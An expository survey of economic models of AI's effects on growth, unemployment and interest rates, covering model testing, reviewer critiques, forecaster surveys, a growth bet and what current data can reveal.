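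A modeller could still use the Austrian model for a stress test by reducing the number of workers that some industries need and following the layoffs, bankruptcies and bank losses for three years. The test would include the feedback from defaults to lending that *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* leaves out. But banks in the Austrian model lend only to firms, so testing mortgages to well-paid professionals would need something closer to the Oxford model, where banks also lend to households. With either model, the modeller would have to choose how many workers AI replaces, unless firms had a rule for comparing the cost of AI with the cost of a worker.

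## Testing whether a model is good enough

A model can suit one question about AI and be useless for another. A modeller can check the fit in seven steps, applied below to the Anthropic Institute's model and the question of whether AI could push US unemployment above 8 percent by the end of 2030.

1. **State the question and the horizon.** "Above 8 percent by the end of 2030" will have a clear answer. "Will AI disrupt the labour market?" will not.
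2. **List what could change the answer.** Here the list includes the speed of adoption, the speed of wage adjustment, weak demand, robotics and an ordinary recession.
3. **Check what the model excludes by assumption.** This one excludes weak demand, robotics and recessions. Each would probably raise unemployment, so a result below 8 percent offers limited reassurance.
4. **Vary the uncertain parameters, together as well as singly.** In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 3.1 percent if wages adjust at once and 15.2 percent if they adjust very slowly, so this parameter decides the answer. Combinations matter too, as in the earlier example of job loss and job finding.
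5. **Test the model on data that did not go into it.** A modeller could set it up with data up to 2000, add the factory job losses of the following decade, and compare the predicted unemployment with the actual figures.
6. **Compare rival models.** If they disagree, the modeller should find the assumption responsible. An average of their answers would hide it.
7. **Say in advance what would count against the model.** For example, the modeller could promise to drop the extreme scenario if firms use AI for less than 20 percent of the work in affected tasks at the end of 2028. Otherwise it is always possible to postpone the predicted date.

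### What the main models include

The table applies the third step to the main models of AI. "Money" means that the model includes a central bank as well as prices or wages set in money. "Endogenous research" means that the model itself determines how fast technology improves.

| Model | Money | Unemployment | Endogenous research | Change of regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's ten-year estimate | No | No | No | No |
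| Lennox and Dixon | No | No | No | No |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | No | No | Yes | Growth can explode |
| Davidson and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Growth can explode |
| Jones and Tonetti | No | No | Yes | Growth can explode |
| GATE | No | No | Yes | Growth accelerates as AI takes over tasks |
| Korinek and Suh | No | No | No | Wages can collapse |
| Caballero | No | No | No | Two possible levels of capital |
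| Anthropic Institute | No | Yes | Partly, since ideas do not improve AI | No |
| Fornaro and Wolf | Yes | Yes | No | Only a floor on interest rates |
| Furman, using FRB/US | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of these models has both money and endogenous research. An economist asking what interest rate a central bank should set while AI speeds up research would have to feed a growth path from one model into another. The two may contradict each other, because the growth path assumes full employment, but a slump in the second model would reduce investment and research, and therefore growth.

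Adding features does not always make a model better. Acemoglu's estimate has none of the four features, but readers can quickly check it and replace any input they doubt.

### What reviewers found in a leading model

Outside reviewers can catch problems that a model's builders miss. The Unjournal published two signed reviews of Aghion, Jones and Jones's 2019 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Seth Benzell gave the paper 80 out of 100 and Philip Trammell gave it 92, but both found important gaps.

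Benzell mainly objects that the paper fixes the saving rate, which rules out a long-run fall in output like the one in *Robots Are Us*. He co-wrote that model and admits to being "a bit of a partisan", but the earlier examples of saving show that the assumption matters.

Trammell found an error in the proof of one of the paper's growth explosions, and the authors have since posted a corrected proof. He also argues that the paper understates its most radical result. If AI does all production and all research, output always becomes infinite at a finite date, however quickly ideas get harder to find. This follows from the explosion condition given earlier, ξ/(1−α) > β, because the left-hand side grows without limit as capital's weight in production, α, approaches 1, and so exceeds any β.

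The paper also treats the automation of research as given, although better technology presumably causes it. Jones and Tonetti's later model partly addresses this, because its machines take over more tasks as new ideas improve the machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones replied that they agreed with all the reviewers' points. None of the errors overturned the main conclusions, but a modeller who plans to build on a published proof should still work through it.

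### The forecasting record of DSGE models

Central banks have been testing their models against data for much longer than economists have been modelling AI. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, tested a standard DSGE model by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, which has sticky prices and wages and 36 estimated parameters. For each Federal Reserve staff forecast from 1992 to 2004, they re-estimated the model using only the data available at the time. They compared its forecasts, up to two years ahead, with those of the staff and of a purely statistical model.

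The DSGE model's errors were similar to those of its rivals and often smaller, but all three methods forecast badly. They had some accuracy in forecasting growth and inflation for the current quarter and almost none for later quarters. In *Forecasts performing badly*, a shorter article on the same research, Edge and Gürkaynak note that economists had treated the model's success against rivals as evidence that it captured how the economy behaves. That success proves little, because the rivals also forecast badly.

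Poor forecasts do not prove the model wrong either. The years studied were unusually calm. If a central bank offsets every rise in inflation that it can foresee, the only changes left are surprises, which even a perfect model cannot predict. The model might still predict well what would happen if the bank behaved differently, and central banks use it mainly for that purpose.

Ricardo Reis (2010), who discussed the paper at its presentation, objected that Edge and Gürkaynak's forecasts used only the most likely value of each parameter, whereas a full Bayesian forecast would average over all plausible values. Averaging matters especially for judging how uncertain a forecast is.

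When the 2008 recession came, human forecasters adjusted faster than the models. In the calmer years of the Austrian comparison, a DSGE model did only about as well as a simple rule. Short-run forecasts, good or bad, should therefore count for little in judging a DSGE model of AI. Comparing the model's response to a known shock, such as the productivity boom of the late 1990s, with what happened would be a better test.

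### Why a good fit to past growth proves little

In a calm economy, we cannot tell right models from wrong ones by how well they predict the ups and downs, because both fail. Testing them against the long-run trend does not help either, because growth has been near 2 percent for 150 years and both kinds of model fit that.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in one model growth has been constant at 1.75 percent a year since 1950. In another, growth rises slowly from 1.5 percent in 1950 to 2 percent in 2026 and keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite in 2276. The second model implies average growth of about 1.6 percent in the first half of the years from 1950 to 2026 and 1.9 percent in the second half. If annual growth typically differs from its trend by 2 percentage points, chance alone would usually make the two averages differ by about half a point. These 76 years of data therefore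 cannot show whether growth is constant or accelerating toward infinite output.

Growth accounting also has the problem that a match with past data may not test the model. Jones and Tonetti's breakdown of growth since 1950 has to match the record, because its baseline includes whatever growth the other terms leave unexplained.

Some forecasts that growth would break with the past have already failed. Early this century, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that progress in computing would let the US economy grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares his forecast with growth from 2002 to 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* notes that the United States has not had a ten-year period of growth above 3.5 percent since 1992–2001. Computers improved enormously after Kurzweil made his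 forecast, so its failure is good evidence against predicting GDP growth directly from a trend in technology, but weaker evidence against models in which growth takes off only when machines can do nearly everything.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) contrasts Acemoglu's forecast of an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year with Epoch AI's suggestion that growth could exceed 20 percent once certain conditions are met. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe what those conditions would have to be.

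They accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth. If machines replace the workers in Solow's model, the economy grows by 10 percent a year with, for instance, a saving rate of 25 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and 0.6 units of output per machine, none of which looks extreme.

Moll and Imas still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6 percent. This exercise exposes careless forecasts, but it relies on intuition about which income levels are plausible, and someone in 1820 would probably have found today's incomes implausible.

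In their argument, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together.

Automation has to be fast and economy-wide. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* points out that American industry took about 50 years to switch from steam to electricity. At the pace Jones and Tonetti estimate for the period since 1950, machines would need 40 years to take over half of the remaining tasks, so doing it in ten would require four times that pace.

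Fast GDP growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. GDP growth is roughly the average growth rate across all parts of the economy, weighted by each part's share of spending. If automated goods receive 30 percent of spending and their output grows by 30 percent a year while everything else grows by 2 percent, GDP grows by 10.4 percent. If their share falls to 10 percent because they become so cheap, GDP grows by only 4.8 percent.

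Some of the rest may go to services that people want from other people, such as those of ballerinas and baristas, the examples given in a Dwarkesh Podcast conversation with Imas and Trammell. But the same conversation notes that people spend part of their income on automated goods, while machines don't buy services from people. Spending could therefore leave the human economy, and its share could shrink even if people's tastes stay the same.

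The third assumption is that someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it. Fornaro and Wolf's model shows how the assumption can fail when income moves to people who save more of it.

AI must also not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. None of the models in the table includes this risk. A rough calculation suggests that steady losses would not stop explosive growth. If incidents destroyed an extra 3 percent of capital each year in the earlier machine-only economy, annual growth would fall from 15 to 13 percent. A larger danger is that firms disconnect AI systems they no longer trust, which would slow automation.

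Finally, AI has to automate research and so make technology improve explosively. Computing power may limit this. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that ten times more computing power would make the programme about five times faster. At that rate, 10 percent more computing power would make it about 7 percent faster. In addition, most cloud computing serves customers rather than researchers.

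The list is somewhat stricter than the theory requires, because the machine-only economy reaches 15 percent growth without any technological progress if households save 70 percent of output. Very capable AI would also make several of the five assumptions more likely at once. The chance that all five hold could therefore be much higher than 17 percent, which is the result if each has an independent 70 percent chance.

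Moll and Imas suggest that people in the AI industry may extrapolate from their own surroundings or be swayed by elegant mathematics. That may be true, but economists could be equally attached to the 2 percent growth trend they grew up with.

### A bet on 15 percent growth

Moll has also bet on his view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless US real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. They stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At these odds, MacAskill's side gains on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent.

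The terms are a good example of stating in advance what would settle a question. They specify the official data series and count only humans as population. Output must be 15 percent above its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count. The slow-growth side wins if no quarter has qualified by the first official estimate for the last quarter of 2033, due in early 2034.

The bet does not test everything Moll and Imas claim. Growth of 12 percent a year would refute their article, but Moll would still win the bet. Even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which total GDP grows 15.4 percent in 2030, would be close to the threshold after subtracting population growth. The odds are also an imperfect guide to beliefs. People who expect explosive growth may demand better odds than their beliefs alone would justify, because prize money matters less to someone who expects everyone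 to become much richer.

Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a longer-term bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether world output or energy use will exceed its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043.

### Replies from those who expect faster growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) wrote before Moll and Imas but answer several of their points. They argue that AI could restore a feedback loop that once accelerated growth. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Firms can build more AI workers whenever it is profitable, which would restore the loop.

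Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. This is a weaker claim than saying explosive growth is likely, and they warn against high confidence.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu's opponent argues that the further a model moves from the setting it was built for, the less anyone can trust its simplifications. Besiroglu replies that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again with the industrial revolution, so a further acceleration would fit the long record. He adds that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year.

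Catch-up growth is useful evidence that an economy can build factories and retrain workers very quickly, which gives some support to the first and third assumptions. But the countries that caught up copied existing technology and often sold their output to richer countries, neither of which the world as a whole can do. The earlier accelerations show that growth can depart from its past trend, but they took generations, so they provide little evidence about 2033.

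In GATE, growth can pass 20 percent long before the whole economy is automated, though this depends partly on the planner's enormous investment in AI.

Both sides therefore accept much the same theory and disagree mainly about speed. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that Jones is on the slower side even though he expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly.

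### What forecasters expect if AI progress is rapid

People might disagree about growth because they expect different AI systems or because they expect different effects from the same systems. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues designed a survey to separate these two explanations. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

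Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it does almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. All respondents then forecast the economy, first according to their overall beliefs and then assuming each scenario in turn.

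| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even AI experts who assume rapid progress expect growth far below the bet's 15 percent. Under the same assumption, economists typically gave a range of 1 to 7 percent for 2045–49, which they thought had an 80 percent chance of including the actual growth rate. They mostly cited slow adoption, ageing, political conflict and shortages of energy and chips.

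The economists expect larger effects on work. In 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults had a job or were looking for one. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives their median forecasts for 2050 as 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow, 57 percent if it is moderate and 55 percent if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues calculate that in the rapid case, about 10 million fewer people would work because of AI.

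Fixing the level of AI progress removes very little of the disagreement between economists. In their forecasts of GDP growth up to 2030, 16 percent of the total variance comes from differences between economists who assume the same AI scenario, and only 0.3 percent comes from disagreement about which scenario will happen. About 98 percent of the disagreement between economists is therefore about AI's economic effects. The rest of the variance is each economist's own uncertainty, with 79 percent about growth within a scenario and 5 percent about which scenario will happen.

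This finding contradicts Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that people disagree mainly about AI's future abilities. But it holds partly because economists expect rapid AI progress to add so little to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability below about 7 percent, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point gap in probability changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress meant 15 percent growth, the same gap would change expected growth by 1.7 points, and disagreement about AI progress would matter a great deal.

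Karger and colleagues mention several limits of their survey. Two people who assume "rapid progress" may imagine different robots, so some apparent disagreement about economics could be about AI. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past values. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts to get their sample. The results measure informed opinion, and nobody can check whose opinion was accurate until the data for 2030 are available.

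### Interest rates as evidence

Investors also have beliefs about growth, and they lose money if they are wrong. Because faster growth requires higher interest rates, a real interest rate close to its usual level suggests that investors do not expect explosive growth soon. Low rates would also suggest that they do not expect a catastrophe, since people who think they have no future have little reason to save, and less saving would push rates up.

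The test is good at detecting certainty about a jump in growth but bad at detecting a modest probability of one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that impatience is 1 percent and θ is 1.5. Growth either stays at 2 percent for 30 years or jumps to 15 percent after five. The table shows the resulting 30-year real interest rate, newly calculated from the same formula.

| Chance of explosive growth | 30-year real interest rate |
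|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 20.3% |

The rate rises so little at first because a bond's payout would be worth almost nothing to people who had become dozens of times richer. The bond's price today therefore depends mostly on what the payout would be worth if growth stayed normal. A normal interest rate can rule out that investors are certain of explosive growth, but not that they give it the 20 percent chance in Moll's bet.

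Many other things also affect interest rates. Benzell says in his Unjournal review that ageing and unequal incomes have created a global savings glut. In simulations he worked on, even automation at five times its historical rate was not enough to offset the glut and raise rates. In Caballero's model and in Fornaro and Wolf's, AI itself eventually lowers rates by moving income to people who save more.

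Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked instead at how bond yields changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard asset-pricing model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely.

Studying changes in bond yields around major AI releases partly avoids the problem of slow forces such as ageing. But there were few such releases, and other news also moved bonds in those weeks. A fall in yields shows only how a release compared with investors' expectations. If they had expected an even better AI model, yields could fall while they remained very optimistic about AI.

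### What the 2026 data can separate

Economists can't tell from current growth figures which of the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios is right. Some of the scenarios will take far fewer years of data to tell apart than others. The next table shows how many years an economist would need before the gap between two scenarios' growth rates was twice the usual error in the average growth rate. It assumes that annual growth typically differs from its trend by 2 percentage points, roughly as in the postwar United States.

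| Comparison | Gap in annual growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas Fed's AI scenario and no AI effect | 0.2 points | 400 |
| Anthropic Institute's modest scenario and no AI | 0.4 points | 100 |
| Economists' rapid and overall forecasts for 2045–49 | 1 point | 16 |
| Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario and no AI | 3.4 points | 2 |
| Anthropic Institute's extreme and substantial scenarios | 10 points | 1 |

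Moneywise reports Dallas Fed figures of 2.1 percent growth in income per person with AI and 1.9 percent without it. That difference is too small to detect from GDP alone in time to be useful.

Investment data are more informative. According to the newsletter Import AI, US spending on computing for AI rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or about 0.7 percent of GDP. This is strong evidence of a boom, but the 2025 total is less than 1 percent of the $25 trillion that the planner in GATE's default run invests worldwide that year. If US spending kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it would reach about $3 trillion in 2028, a tenth of today's GDP, so modellers who assume that the trend continues will soon be able to check whether it has.

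Data on firms' use of AI mostly show how many firms have started using it. The 18 percent of US firms that used AI in late 2025 could be using it for one email a week or for half of their work. The scenarios depend on how much of their work firms use AI for and how often it replaces the worker, and the usual surveys don't measure either well.

Productivity growth has not visibly accelerated. US total factor productivity grew by about 1 percent a year in the five years to 2025, and Federal Reserve economists find only small effects of AI so far. This is evidence against models that predict large gains by now, but not against models in which firms first have to reorganize. The newsletter Import AI describes research suggesting that official figures miss much of AI's improvement in quality. Mismeasurement is a weaker explanation for the small effects when other firms use AI as an input, because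 statisticians count what those firms sell.

The employment evidence is the most disputed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, cited by Karger and colleagues, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19 percent. But a Danish study found a similar decline that had no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI, and a Dallas Fed study found no fall in wages in exposed sectors. Employment could have fallen without pay falling because wages adjust slowly, as in the Anthropic Institute's model, or because hiring slumped for other reasons.

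Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would help to tell these explanations apart. It would also show, years before GDP data does, how often AI replaces workers, which is one of the numbers that differ between the substantial and extreme scenarios. GATE's default run can be tested sooner because it projects that world output will grow by 23 percent in 2027.
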